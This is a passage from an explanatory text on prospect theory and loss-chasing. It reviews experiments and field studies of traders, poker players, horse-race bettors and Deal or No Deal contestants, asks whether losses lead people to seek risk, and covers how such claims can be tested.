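| Flip again only after a loss | +1 (½), 0 (¼), −2 (¼) | −0.209 |
| Flip again only after a gain | +2 (¼), 0 (¼), −1 (½) | +0.013 |
| Flip twice whatever happens | +2 (¼), 0 (½), −2 (¼) | −0.108 |

The best plan is to flip again only after a gain. Its value is 0.293 × 1.84 − 0.439 × 1.2 = +0.013, so the investor takes the first flip, though she would refuse a single flip on its own. Without probability weighting and with the 1992 value of λ, this was the worst of the five plans.

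If she loses the first flip, stopping is worth −1.20. Flipping again gives her an even chance of breaking even or being $2 down, which is worth 0.439 × (−2.21) = −0.97, so she flips. If she wins the first flip, stopping is worth 1 and flipping again is worth 0.439 × 1.84 = 0.81, so she stops. Either way, she does the opposite of what she planned. She flips again only after a loss, which was the worst plan in the table when she started.

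Her choices change because the weights she gives to outcomes change. Before the first flip, two wins or two losses in a row are half as likely as a single win or loss but get two-thirds as much weight, so she is more attracted to large gains and more afraid of large losses. After the first flip, the second is an even chance, and she no longer overweights the extreme result.

Without probability weighting, the investor would not make this plan, but she would make the same later choices, as in the earlier example. She would keep to her plan only if she gave a 50% chance a weight above 0.54.

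More rounds allow a plan with more skewed outcomes, so a more loss-averse investor will start gambling. The limit on λ, the measure of loss aversion, is 1 for one flip, 1.23 for two and 1.42 for three. Barberis found that a gambler with the 1992 parameters will start only if at least 26 rounds are available. With 26, she can plan to stop if she loses the first flip, and otherwise to play until her winnings are gone or the rounds run out. This plan has a value only just above zero, with a 50% chance of losing $1, a 42% chance of breaking even and an 8% chance of finishing ahead, by $6.45 on average.

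### Naive investors who never stop

In the two-flip example, a sophisticated investor does not start because she knows she will end up following the plan worth −0.209. If she can commit to the loss-exit plan, she starts. A naive investor starts without commitment.

Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, describe how a naive gambler could become sophisticated. She observes what she actually did, assumes that she will do the same in later periods, and makes a new choice for each situation. With T periods, her choices match those of a sophisticated gambler after at most T − 1 repetitions of this process. With two flips, one repetition is enough for her to refuse to gamble. They found that stronger probability weighting requires more repetitions.

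Ebert and Strack (2015) proved in *Until the Bitter End* that, in the model without a deadline, a naive investor who weights probabilities never chooses to stop gambling if the market offers enough trading strategies. She continues until she has no money left, whether she has been winning or losing.

Suppose an investor is $10 ahead and can bet pennies on fair coin flips. She plans to stop after winning another 95 cents or losing 5 cents. She has a 5% chance of winning the 95 cents but weights it as if it were 12%, so the plan seems about 7 cents better than stopping now. When she reaches either limit, she can make another similar plan. Such plans also appeal to her when she is behind, so stopping never looks best to her.

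Ebert and Strack concluded that probability weighting combined with naivety gives unrealistic predictions in many settings. One reply, *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014), showed that a naive investor can quit voluntarily if she is able to toss a coin to decide whether to stop. If her best plan includes some chance of quitting now, she may quit before she can replace the plan.

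A deadline also limits how much skewness she can create. But it does not by itself guarantee that she stops, because Ebert and Strack's result still holds if a single gamble can have arbitrarily large outcomes. *A Casino Gambling Model Under Cumulative Prospect Theory* gives a method for solving Barberis's problem with both a deadline and randomization, for naive and precommitted gamblers.

Real investors seldom face a fixed deadline. The relevant horizon may end when the reference point resets, for example when an investor sells or at the end of the week. A short horizon is then plausible even for someone who could hold an investment for years. However, the modeler must also choose when the reset happens, and the prediction depends on that choice.

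### Traders who had to state their limits

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025) compared plans that a brokerage required traders to submit with the trades they later made, which is unusually direct evidence. Their 2023 working paper covers 187,521 traders in more than 150 countries and about 15.6 million positions between June 2013 and August 2015. Most trades were in contracts that pay the change in an exchange rate. The median trader's position lasted 3.6 hours and, through borrowing, was 100 times as large as the money put up.

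Traders had to set a loss limit and a gain limit for every position. The brokerage automatically closed a position if the price reached either limit, but until then the trader could move the limits or close the position herself. A loss limit closer to the purchase price than the gain limit indicates a loss-exit plan.

Traders had a modest preference for loss-exit plans over gain-exit plans. Loss-exit was the most common type of plan for 46% of traders, gain-exit for 32%, and equally distant limits, the brokerage's default, for 22%. The gap was smaller across individual positions, of which 39% had loss-exit plans and 34% had gain-exit plans.

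Traders' later actions were more one-sided. They most often moved the loss limit further away when a position was losing, and closed the position before it reached the gain limit when it was winning. Heimer and colleagues found almost the same pattern when they examined only positions that had started with loss-exit plans.

At the start, the median position's gain limit was 3.9 percentage points further from the purchase price than its loss limit, after allowing for borrowing. By the close, the loss limit was 5.5 points further away than the gain limit. In simulations, returns under the original limits had a skewness of +0.3, but traders' actual returns had a skewness of −3.29. Fewer than 40% of positions closed at a loss, but those losses were much larger than the gains.

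These records don't show why traders abandoned their limits. Traders knew they could revise the limits, so some may have entered them without meaning to follow them, and others may have changed their forecast of the exchange rate. Traders also left the limits unchanged on 46% of positions.

### Flips with and without binding plans

To control the odds and make plans binding, Heimer and colleagues ran experiments with 2,621 people in total. In the main one, 295 people could bet 50 cents at a time on fair coin flips, keeping any money they did not bet. They were divided into three groups:

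- The one-shot group could take a single flip.
- The sequential group could take up to 26 flips, seeing each result before choosing whether to continue.
- The binding-plan group could also take up to 26 flips, but first entered a gain limit and a loss limit. If they started, the flips continued automatically until they reached a limit or the final round.

Both groups with 26 rounds received $13 to bet with, and nobody could start again after stopping. Another experiment used 10-cent bets and added a group with nonbinding limits, who received a message when they reached a limit and could then choose to continue. A further version removed the initial gift of money by offering a choice between 10 cents for certain and an even chance of 20 cents or nothing.

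| Share who started betting | One-shot | Sequential | Binding plan | Nonbinding plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-cent bets | 61% | 82% | 95% | Not tested |
| 10-cent bets | 68% | 85% | 94% | 93% |
| 10-cent bets, no initial gift | 39% | 67% | 79% | Not tested |

In every version, more people accepted the first flip when more flips could follow, and still more accepted it when they could bind themselves to a plan. The gift of money increased betting overall but did not cause the differences between groups. People also didn't seem to think that clever limits would increase their average winnings. When Heimer and colleagues told one group that any pair of limits gives an average result of zero, 96% accepted the first flip, compared with 95% of those who weren't told.

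In the main experiment, 84% of those who started under a binding plan had chosen a loss-exit plan, and 7% a gain-exit plan. On average, a person's gain limit was 3.2 times their loss limit. This is higher than the ratio between the average gain limit ($7.99) and the average loss limit ($4.20), because some people set very low loss limits and so had very high ratios.

People in the sequential group chose differently from these plans. They were 19 percentage points less likely to play a second round after winning the first than after losing it. The gap grew to 27 points for a third round, whereas the binding plans implied a 12-point gap in the opposite direction. The first result was random, so differences between the people who won and those who lost can't explain this pattern.

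The final results also differed. The binding plans gave a 49% chance of finishing behind and a 40% chance of finishing ahead, while 36% of the sequential group finished behind and 48% finished ahead. Because more people had started in the binding-plan group, which could have made the comparison unfair, Heimer and colleagues randomly removed enough loss-exit planners to make the groups equal in size. The difference remained statistically significant.

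Earlier two-round experiments gave conflicting results about people's plans. Heimer and colleagues report that Ploner, as well as Andrade and Iyer, found that people planned to bet more after a gain, while Barkan and Busemeyer found that they planned to bet more after a loss. But in all three studies, people took more risk after an actual loss than after an actual gain. Two rounds leave little room for a skewed plan, and some of these experiments forced people to take the first bet.

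### How well probability weighting explains the results

Heimer and colleagues conclude that cumulative prospect theory, with a reference point fixed until betting ends, fits their results best. The direction of the plans, their later reversal and the demand for commitment all match the two-flip example.

The sizes of the limits match less well. In the simulations, everyone who starts with a loss-exit plan sets the smallest possible loss limit and a gain limit too high to matter. The participants' average loss limit allowed them to fall more than eight bets behind, and their average gain limit was 16 bets. Many participants also accepted a single fair coin flip, which no one with the 1992 prospect-theory parameters would do.

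To test whether skewness itself attracts people, Heimer and colleagues offered 148 other people a choice with no later rounds. They could take $3 for certain, a gamble that paid $6 with a 40% chance and $1 otherwise, or a gamble that paid $5 with a 60% chance and nothing otherwise. All three options pay $3 on average, and the two gambles have the same variance. About 76% chose a gamble, and 77% of those who gambled chose the positively skewed one, which had the $6 prize.

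The 1992 value function, with a weighting exponent of 0.65 and a reference point of $3, also ranks that gamble above the other (−1.1 against −1.3). But it ranks both below the certain $3, and the $6 gamble becomes better than the $3 only if λ is below 1.10. The experiment is therefore evidence of a taste for positive skewness, but it also suggests that many participants had little or no loss aversion.

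Other theories fit the reversal less well, as the next table shows. Rank-dependent utility weights probabilities as prospect theory does but applies utility to total wealth.

| Explanation | Will she start a series of fair flips? | How do her later choices differ from her plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting with a fixed reference point | Yes, if there are enough rounds | She continues longer after losses and stops sooner after gains |
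| Weighting with a reference point that resets completely each round | Yes, if there are enough rounds | She stops when too few rounds remain, whether she has won or lost |
| Loss aversion and an unforeseen change of reference point | No, she needs favorable odds | She stops sooner than planned, equally after gains and losses |
| Rank-dependent utility | Yes, for some parameters | She usually continues to the end, whatever the results |
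| Expected utility with a concave u | No | They do not differ |

### The disagreement over a moving reference point

The third explanation in the table comes from Strub and Li, who concluded that only naive investors with nonrecursive updating behave realistically. Heimer and colleagues argue that this kind of naivety can't explain their data, because it predicts the same early stopping after gains and losses.

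Strub and Li asked why investors stay in a stock market with favorable average returns, while Heimer and colleagues asked why people start a fair gamble with one plan and then follow another. Strub and Li's model leaves out diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting, so its loss-averse investor refuses every fair plan at the start. The model can't explain why a fair flip becomes more attractive when 25 more may follow it.

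Adaptation and weighting also lead to opposite mistakes after a loss. In the earlier two-flip example without weighting, the investor plans to try to win her loss back, but adapts to half of it and stops. With weighting, she plans to accept the loss but then tries to win it back. Participants in these experiments mostly made the second mistake.

Their reference points may still have moved. In the weighted example, suppose the investor's reference point moves 42% of the way after a loss and 71% of the way after a gain, the average rates from the questionnaires. After losing the first flip, she values flipping again at −0.58 and stopping at −0.74, so she continues. After winning, she values flipping again at 0.16 and stopping at 0.34, so she stops. She would stop after losing only if her reference point moved at least about 87% of the way. The experiments therefore count against a complete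 reset after each round but are compatible with considerable adaptation.

An experimenter could separate the effect of probability weighting from that of an adapting reference point by varying the time between a loss and the next choice. All else equal, probability weighting should lead to the same choice after a minute as after a week. If the reference point is adapting, people should become less willing to bet the longer they wait after a loss. Another test would be to pay out each result before the next flip. If this completely resets the reference point, people who have won and people who have lost should then make the same choices.

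Favorable bets would test Strub and Li's explanation more directly, because the investor in their model would agree to start betting. The experimenter could record each investor's plan, let them trade for many periods, and compare how often they stop earlier than planned after gains and after losses. Equal rates would support the model, while continued betting after losses would point to probability weighting or diminishing sensitivity.

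### Does the plan show what she wants?

If investors prefer one choice before a loss and another after it, it is unclear which serves them better, because probability weighting distorts the plan and the later choice reflects a dislike of accepting losses.

Heimer and colleagues wanted a question that would get the same answer after gains and losses. They showed 160 people the result of the first flip, then asked for the largest total gain and loss they would accept, including that result. The gain limits averaged 2.4 times the loss limits after one result and 3.3 times after the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. People still wanted to stop sooner after losses than after gains, as in the original plans. Heimer and colleagues therefore treated the plan as the better guide to what people want.

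By that standard, playing leaves the naive investor in the two-flip example worse off. She expected her plan to be slightly better than not playing, but what she actually does is as bad to her as a certain loss of 14 cents. In simulations with 26 rounds, Heimer and colleagues found that many naive gamblers would pay one to two times the amount of a single bet to avoid the game. Sophisticated gamblers would pay up to 1.66 times the amount of a single bet for a way to bind themselves to their plans. These figures depend on the assumed preferences, and they measure how much the gamblers dislike the risk, since fair flips lose no money on average.

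The experiment with 160 people also raises a problem for the theory behind these figures. Prospect theory values final results and their probabilities, so asking a naive investor about total gains and losses should not change whether she wants another flip. If it does, she may have been paying too much attention to the last result, a tendency the model leaves out.

In *Who Are I*, He and Zhou argue that no common standard exists for comparing naive, sophisticated and precommitted people. They cite a case involving impatience in which a sophisticated person does worse in the long run than a naive one, because she expects to act badly later and so acts too soon.

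### What loss limits achieve

Binding limits make people follow their plans, and they also lead more people to start gambling. In the main experiment, the share who started rose from 82% without binding limits to 95% with them. Heimer and colleagues interpret the increase as evidence that some people foresee that they would break an unenforced plan.

The results for nonbinding limits complicate that interpretation. In the experiment with 10-cent bets, 93% of participants started gambling when the limits were nonbinding, compared with 94% when they were binding. People who expected to ignore their limits should have been less willing to start when the limits were nonbinding. Heimer and colleagues suggest an "illusion of commitment", in which people foresee the temptation but overestimate how well a nonbinding limit will restrain them. Alternatively, setting limits may make the gamble more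 appealing even to people who are not thinking about self-control.

To make participants take the limits seriously, the experimenters asked for them before revealing whether they would be binding. Even so, 81% of participants who reached a nonbinding limit continued betting. Most of the limits they reached were loss limits, and in 56% of those cases the person continued to the end. The skewness of the results fell from 0.47 under the plans to 0.28, whereas in the sequential group it had turned negative. Participants with nonbinding limits could not stop before reaching a limit, so they could chase losses but not take gains early.

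A loss limit that an investor can change may therefore encourage her to take a risk without protecting her afterward. Heimer and colleagues raise this concern about a European rule that requires investment firms to notify clients when their portfolios have lost 10% since the start of the quarter. They did not test such notices, and a warning from an adviser may work differently from a limit that someone chose for a coin-flipping game. But in the currency contracts they studied, active individual traders lost money on average, so anything that encourages more of this trading is likely to lose investors money.

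Even a binding loss limit enforces only half of a loss-exit plan, because it makes the investor stop after a loss but doesn't make her continue after a gain. In the two-flip example, an investor with a $1 limit stops after the first flip whether she wins or loses. To her, that single flip is as bad as a certain loss of 5 cents, which is better than the 14 cents without a limit but worse than not playing. The experiment's binding plans also made people continue after gains, unlike an ordinary stop-loss order.

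## Testing the prediction on traders and bettors, and ruling out other explanations

The currency traders had to enter their limits in advance, so Heimer and colleagues could compare the traders' plans with their trades. Most records of trading and betting show only what people did. A researcher using such records to test whether losses make people seek risk must choose a measure of risk, a period over which to count losses, and a group to compare with the people who lost. Different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same behavior.

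### Stakes, variance and odds

Suppose a bettor is down k dollars and wants to win it all back with one fair bet. At odds of o to 1, a winning bet earns o dollars for each dollar staked, so she must stake k/o. The bet has a variance of k²/o and a skewness of (o − 1)/√o. Longer odds therefore mean a smaller stake, a smaller variance and more positive skewness.

The last two columns of the table give values for three such bets, calculated with the 1992 functions for a bettor whose reference point has not moved. Stopping is worth −17.07 to her.

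| Odds | Stake | Chance of winning | Variance | Skewness | Value without weighting | Value with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | $20 | 2 in 3 | 200 | −0.71 | −14.96 | −15.68 |
| Even | $10 | 1 in 2 | 100 | 0 | −15.71 | −14.26 |
| 5 to 1 | $2 | 1 in 6 | 20 | +1.79 | −16.70 | −14.03 |

All three bets are better than stopping, and probability weighting again reverses their order, here putting the $2 long shot slightly ahead. If she normally stakes $5 at even odds, a bet with a variance of 25, the $20 bet looks like a large increase in risk. The long shot looks like a decrease in both stake and variance, although she is trying just as hard to break even.

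"Riskier" can also mean less likely to win, and by that measure the $20 bet is the safest of the three. This ambiguity may be why studies of bettors seem to disagree. In *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, Suhonen and Saastamoinen (2018) followed individual horse-race bettors from one bet to the next. After gains, the bettors made riskier bets and mostly spent what they had won. After losses, they made safer bets, which Suhonen and Saastamoinen call a "playing safe effect", but still showed a preference for breaking even. A bettor can do both by trying to win her money back with a less risky bet.

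Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou found that sports bettors chose more skewed bets after losses, which fits the last column of the table. Long shots can also appeal to a bettor whose reference point has fully adapted, so the evidence for a lagging reference point is the change in bettors' taste for them after a loss.

Some studies record only whether people keep trading or betting after a loss. In these studies, a trader who continues but halves her positions counts as chasing her losses, although researchers who measured position size would classify her as cautious.

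### The period over which losses count

A gambler who won $300 this morning and lost $100 in the last hour is ahead for the day but behind for the hour. A researcher who measures gains and losses over either period is guessing when the gambler's reference point last reset.

Coval and Shumway (2005), in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, split the trading day of proprietary traders at the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, into morning and afternoon. Traders who had lost money in the morning regularly took above-average risk in the afternoon. They also bought contracts at higher prices, and sold them at lower prices, than had previously prevailed. Their willingness to accept worse prices suggests that they wanted the extra risk and did not merely face a more turbulent market. Prospect theory allows for this: an investor whose reference point has not adjusted to a $1,000 loss would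 pay up to about $90 for a fair coin flip that could win the money back.

Coval and Shumway describe these traders as highly loss-averse. Loss aversion and a lagging reference point can't by themselves make a fair gamble attractive, but they can make a favorable one attractive, and professional traders may have favorable bets available. The traders' afternoon risk-taking is therefore better evidence of a lagging reference point than of an S-shaped value function.

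Other traders may measure their gains and losses over a much longer period. *Let's call it quits* (Fraser-Mackenzie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examined 707,152 transactions by 5,379 spread traders, who bet on market prices, between September 2004 and April 2013. It tested whether traders' decisions to stop trading depended on whether their cash balance was above or below their break-even point. Changes in wealth around that point strongly affected the decision to stop. Traders with a more profitable history reacted less when their balance fell below it.

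In online poker, the relevant period seems to be short. Lambrecht's *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping* (2023, revised November 2025) reports that Eil and Lien compared several ways of dividing play into sessions and found that breaks of one to two hours fitted players' behavior best. Lambrecht therefore ends a session when a player has been away for an hour, and checks the results using a two-hour cutoff.

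This definition has a weakness, because losing can change how long people stay away. Lambrecht (2023) found in the study's first version, *More skill, less bias?*, that most players waited about six hours longer to start their next session after a losing one. If a player takes a 90-minute walk after a bad loss and comes back to recover it, the one-hour rule counts her return as a new session starting from zero, so the analysis misses her attempt to recover the earlier loss.

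### Whom to compare with the losers

Smith, Levere and Kurtzman (2009), in *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses*, compared how experienced players played after winning and after losing a large pot. The players typically became less cautious after a large loss. The Irrelevant Investor quotes the economist Allison Schrager's summary of what appears to be the same research, covering more than 500,000 online hands. About two-thirds of the players were looser after a loss than after a win, meaning they were more likely to bet to stay in. If past results made no difference, the figure would be about half.

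Comparing how players behave after losses and after wins can't show which of the two changed their behavior. They may have taken more risk after losing or less risk after winning, and only a comparison with their play at ordinary times could distinguish these. If people take more risk after both, comparing losses with wins also makes the effect of losing look too small.

Lambrecht raises another problem with these data, which is that people in an ordinary online game come and go between hands. A player who has just lost a large pot to a weak opponent has a good reason to stay, since that opponent now holds her money and may lose it again. If she has instead won all of the weak opponent's money, he leaves, and she might too. Because she stays after losing and leaves after winning, she looks as if she is chasing losses when she is only choosing her opponents well.

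To avoid this, Lambrecht used two-player tournaments on PokerStars from November 2016 to February 2017. Both players pay the same entry fee, $3.50 or $60, and play until one has all the chips. Neither can cash out mid-match, and the next match is against someone new. Lambrecht tested whether each player ended sessions more often when ahead or when behind.

The first version covered the 200 most frequent players in each of three formats. Of the 598 classified, 72 were reliably more likely to stop when ahead, which Lambrecht calls chasing, and 53 were reliably more likely to stop when behind. The remaining 79% showed no reliable pattern. At Lambrecht's 1% significance level, chance alone would have put about six players in the first two groups. So some players chase losses, but an average over all players would describe few individuals.

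Skilled players were more likely to chase, and the 2025 revision, which covers the most frequent 1% of players, reports the same. Less skilled players tended to stop when behind. Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since Lambrecht reads them as showing that traders with a profitable past chase less. But the studies are hard to compare, because one counts losses over an hour or two and the other over the life of an account, and past profit is only a rough measure of skill.

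Skill also makes chasing harder to interpret. A good player makes money on average from every match, so when she continues after a loss she accepts a favorable gamble, which even a fairly risk-averse person might do. Her decision to stop when she is ahead is the behavior that needs explaining, because she gives up the same favorable gamble.

### Deal or No Deal

The television game *Deal or No Deal* avoids many of these difficulties because the contestants know the odds. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) studied 151 contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States between 2002 and 2007.

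In the standard version, a contestant picks one of 26 briefcases, each holding a different prize. In the Dutch show the prizes range from €0.01 to €5 million and average about €400,000. In each round she opens some of the other briefcases, which eliminates those prizes, and then a "banker" offers to buy hers. If she refuses every offer, she gets the prize in her briefcase. The offers start below 10% of the average remaining prize and approach 100% in later rounds.

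Post and colleagues called a contestant a loser if her average remaining prize would be in the lowest third for that round even if she eliminated the smallest remaining prize. They called her a winner if her average would be in the highest third even if she eliminated the largest. Dutch losers accepted 14% of offers and Dutch winners accepted 25%, compared with 31% for other Dutch contestants. The German and American shows had the same pattern. The gap for losers probably understates the effect, because the banker offered them a higher percentage of their average prize, which should have made them more willing to accept.

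A lagging reference point can explain why both groups gambled more. Post and colleagues use the 1992 value function to analyze a contestant with two prizes left, €25,000 and €75,000. If her reference point is the average, €50,000, she will accept any offer above €44,169. If she has come down from much larger prizes and her reference point is still €75,000, she will refuse anything below €52,255, which is more than the average. If she has come up from smaller prizes and her reference point is €25,000, she will refuse anything below €47,745. This is higher than the €44,169 in the first case because neither prize would be a loss.

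They then estimated the reference point from the contestants' choices with the formula

R = B × (θ₁ + θ₂d₂ + θ₃d₀)

where B is the current offer, and d₂ and d₀ are the changes in the average remaining prize over the last two rounds and since the start, as fractions of the current average. A negative θ₂ or θ₃ means that the reference point stays too high after bad luck and too low after good luck. In the Dutch data both were negative, with a much larger coefficient on recent changes. Post and colleagues also assumed that the reference point never lies outside the range of possible offers in the next round, which improved the fit.

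The prospect-theory model predicted 85% of Dutch decisions correctly, compared with 76% for expected utility theory. Always predicting "No Deal" would have done about as well as expected utility theory, since even the contestants with the highest acceptance rate refused 69% of their offers. The prospect-theory model also has six parameters to fit, while the expected-utility model has four.

A contestant called Frank is an example of how bad luck can make someone risk-seeking. In the seventh round he eliminated a €500,000 prize, and the average of his remaining prizes fell from €102,006 to €2,508. By the last round he had two prizes left, €10 and €10,000, and the banker offered him €6,000. He refused, even though the offer was higher than the gamble's average value of €5,005, and he won €10.

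The 1992 value function does not predict that Frank would refuse €6,000. The gamble is most attractive from a reference point of about €10,000, and even then it is worth only as much as a certain €5,456. Adding probability weights raises this to about €5,930, which is still less than €6,000. If Frank had measured his losses from €102,006, he would have been almost neutral toward risk and accepted about €5,020, because both prizes would have felt like enormous losses. Without probability weights, the function predicts his refusal only if the exponent is below 0.76 and the reference point is near the larger prize. Imai and colleagues' average exponent for losses, 0.71, is low enough.

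Susanne, a German contestant, turned down €125,000 for an even chance of €100,000 or €150,000. A reference point that stayed at €100,000 would explain refusing offers only up to €122,745. Such a reference point can make a lucky person less cautious, but it can't make her prefer a gamble to receiving its average value for certain, because v is concave for gains.

Losers' risk-seeking does not seem to come just from playing for smaller prizes, which might make people care less about risk. Dutch losers were on average playing for more than German and American contestants in the neutral group, yet only the losers sought risk. In classroom versions of the game, Post and colleagues multiplied the prizes by ten and found that the amounts had a limited effect compared with earlier luck. They did not claim to have refuted expected utility theory, because a utility function with convex stretches that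 shifted with past results could also fit. Their contestants also lost only prospects of winning and never had to pay for a bad round, so these results are better evidence about expectations as reference points than about money already spent.

### Beliefs about the next result

Outside a game show, a person who takes more risk after a loss may think that the odds have improved. An investor who expects a fallen share to rebound will keep it or buy more. If instead her reference point lags, she should be attracted to any gamble that could recover the loss, including a bet that the share will keep falling or a bet on something unrelated. What she trades next, and in which direction, therefore helps to separate the two explanations. A total such as "afternoon risk" omits both details.

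Coval and Shumway's evidence makes one version of this explanation unlikely, namely that losing traders knew something others did not. Other market participants appeared to distinguish the losing traders' trades from those of people with real information. The losing traders may still have believed that they had such information.

The odds can also change. A market that has just crashed may offer better returns, or it may stay volatile, which makes an unchanged position riskier. Comparing people who lost with people who gained in the same market on the same day removes most of this problem.

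People may misjudge their own ability in games of skill. Lambrecht suggests that success makes good poker players overconfident about winning their money back. If so, they should chase less in games that depend more on luck. The evidence is unsettled. In the first version of the study, chasing was equally common in fast matches and in slower ones, where skill counts for more. The 2025 revision reports that both kinds of stopping pattern were more common where skill mattered more. A cleaner test would be to offer the same players a coin flip after a losing session.

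### Other people's money

Suppose a bank pays a trader 10% of any profit she has made by the end of the year, and nothing if she has made a loss. On the last day she is $100,000 down. If she stops, she gets no bonus. She also gets none if she bets $100,000 on a fair coin flip, because winning would only bring her back to zero. A flip for $200,000 gives her an even chance of a $10,000 bonus, and a flip for $500,000 gives her an even chance of $40,000. She would want the largest flip available even without unusual preferences, because the bank bears the loss.

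By the earlier rule for stakes, a trader who counts the $100,000 as her own loss and has not adapted to it most prefers a coin flip for about that amount and refuses any above $150,000. The size of the bet thus separates the two explanations, because prospect theory predicts bets about large enough to break even, whereas the bonus rewards going far past that point. A researcher can also check whether risk-taking changes on the date the bonus resets, and whether people who trade only their own money behave the same way.

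Famous cases of rogue trading are poor evidence for the prediction. Lambrecht cites Nick Leeson, who lost more than $1 billion of Barings Bank's money, as an extreme example of someone who raised his bets after losses. But a trader who hopes to hide a loss, and will lose his job if anyone finds it, has reason to gamble again whatever his reference point is.

### Anger, tiredness and who keeps playing

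A lagging reference point changes which gambles a person wants, but it should not make her worse at a game. Lambrecht found that chasers played worse when behind, while players with no reliable stopping pattern did not. The chasers won 53.8% of their matches when they were not behind in the session and 52.6% when they were. Because of the site's fee, a player in the $3.50 matches has to win about 51.5% to break even, so this drop cuts her expected profit by about half.

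Tiredness could produce such a decline if chasers fall behind mostly late in long sessions. When Lambrecht controlled for the number of matches already played and the stakes and speed of the game, the difference shrank from 1.15 to 0.83 percentage points and was only marginally significant. Session length by itself had no reliable effect. Anger could still explain the decline, as could a deliberate switch to riskier tactics that win less often.

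The drop also counts against a purely economic account of chasing, in which professional players set a daily income target and play until they reach it. A player with a target may play longer after a bad start, but she has no reason to play each match differently. With a $50 target, she would also keep playing when she was $20 ahead, whereas if her reference point were her starting balance, her play would depend on whether she was ahead or behind.

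Checking whether risk-seeking fades after a delay is a weak test of whether anger causes it, because anger subsides over time and reference points also adapt. Comparing the bets players choose with the amounts they lost is more useful. An angry player may bet wildly after any painful loss, but she has no particular reason to choose a bet that would recover exactly what she lost.

The average stake can also rise without anyone betting more. In a group of 100 bettors, half might always stake $10 and half $50, for an average of $30. If all of them lose and 40 of the $10 bettors go home, the remaining 60 stake about $43 on average, though each is betting the same amount as before. If the researcher counts those who left as staking nothing, the average falls to $26. Researchers can avoid mistaking a higher average for greater risk-taking by following the same people over time and keeping those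 who stop betting in the sample.

*Deal or No Deal* has a selection problem too, because anyone still playing in the eighth round has refused seven offers and is probably bolder than most. Post and colleagues compared losers with other contestants in the same round, which deals with much of this problem. In poker, selection can instead make chasing losses look rarer than it is, because a player who loses all her money has to stop. Lambrecht studied only very frequent players, partly to exclude people who had run out of funds, but the results may not apply to someone who plays once a month.

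### Gambling to survive

A person can also have good reason to gamble near a threshold, such as bankruptcy, even if every extra dollar is worth the same to her. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, worked this out with dynamic programming, which values each choice by the positions it can lead to. The model's decision-maker has no reference point and does not distort probabilities. It maximizes its expected total gain, counting later gains for less, and the game ends in ruin if its wealth falls to zero.

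In one example, the safe option loses 16 each period. The risky option wins 30 with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise loses 50, an average loss of 18. When ruin is distant, the safe option is better. But with a wealth of 16 or less, the safe option means certain ruin, while the risky one gives a 40% chance of surviving. Ruin costs 100,000 in this example, and each period of delay reduces its present cost by 5%. Surviving even one more period is worth 4,750, so a 40% chance of doing so is worth 1,900, far more than the extra 2 the gamble loses on average. In all 69 cases of this kind that Chen tried, the best policy was to gamble when closest to ruin.

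The result reverses when both options make money on average. If the safe option gains 1 and the risky one wins 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30, the risky one gains 5.1 on average. The best policy is still to take the safe option whenever wealth is below 30, because a single loss would bankrupt the decision-maker. So the same decision-maker looks cautious when the options gain money on average and reckless when they lose it, much as prospect theory predicts for gains and losses. Chen does not claim that this explains how people behave.

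Comparing traders who have the same wealth but different histories can help separate Chen's explanation from a lagging reference point. Suppose two traders each have $100 and go bankrupt below $80, but one began the month with $150 and the other with $50. In Chen's model, they choose the same way because they face the same problem. If their reference points lag, the first is more likely than the second to take a fair gamble. The two explanations also differ on favorable gambles. Near ruin, Chen's decision-maker turns down a favorable gamble for a small sure gain, whereas someone below her reference point should find a favorable gamble especially attractive if it could recover her loss.

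The model fits a company that is running out of cash better than it fits a bettor, because the company loses money even if it does nothing, while a bettor can stop betting without losing any more.

A personal target can have a similar effect. Someone who has $900 and owes $1,000 in rent tomorrow may flip a coin for $100 because $900 will not keep her in her apartment. If she also lost $100 this morning, we can't tell from her choice whether the rent or the loss led her to gamble. To separate the two, a researcher would need to find people with the same loss and no rent due, or with the same rent due and no loss.

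### Checking a claim that losses led to risk-seeking

Suppose a newspaper reports that investors took 20% more risk after losing. Before accepting that their reference points lagged, a reader should ask:

- **What rose by 20%?** It could be the stake, the variance, the odds or the number of people who carried on.
- **When did the loss begin and end?** A result that holds for losses over one hour but vanishes for losses over two may depend on where the researcher drew the line.
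- **What is the 20% measured against?** The same people's ordinary behavior is a better standard than their behavior after gains.
- **Did the next gamble have the same odds, and did they know it?** If not, a change in beliefs or in the market could be enough.
- **Who would have paid for another loss?** Bonuses, bankruptcy and an employer's money all make large gambles more attractive.
- **What happened to those who quit?** Leaving them out can create an increase that no individual made.
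- **Did people with more to recover take larger gambles?** If they did, and they favored gambles that would just bring them back to even, then anger, a general belief in a rebound and a bonus for profits all become less likely explanations.
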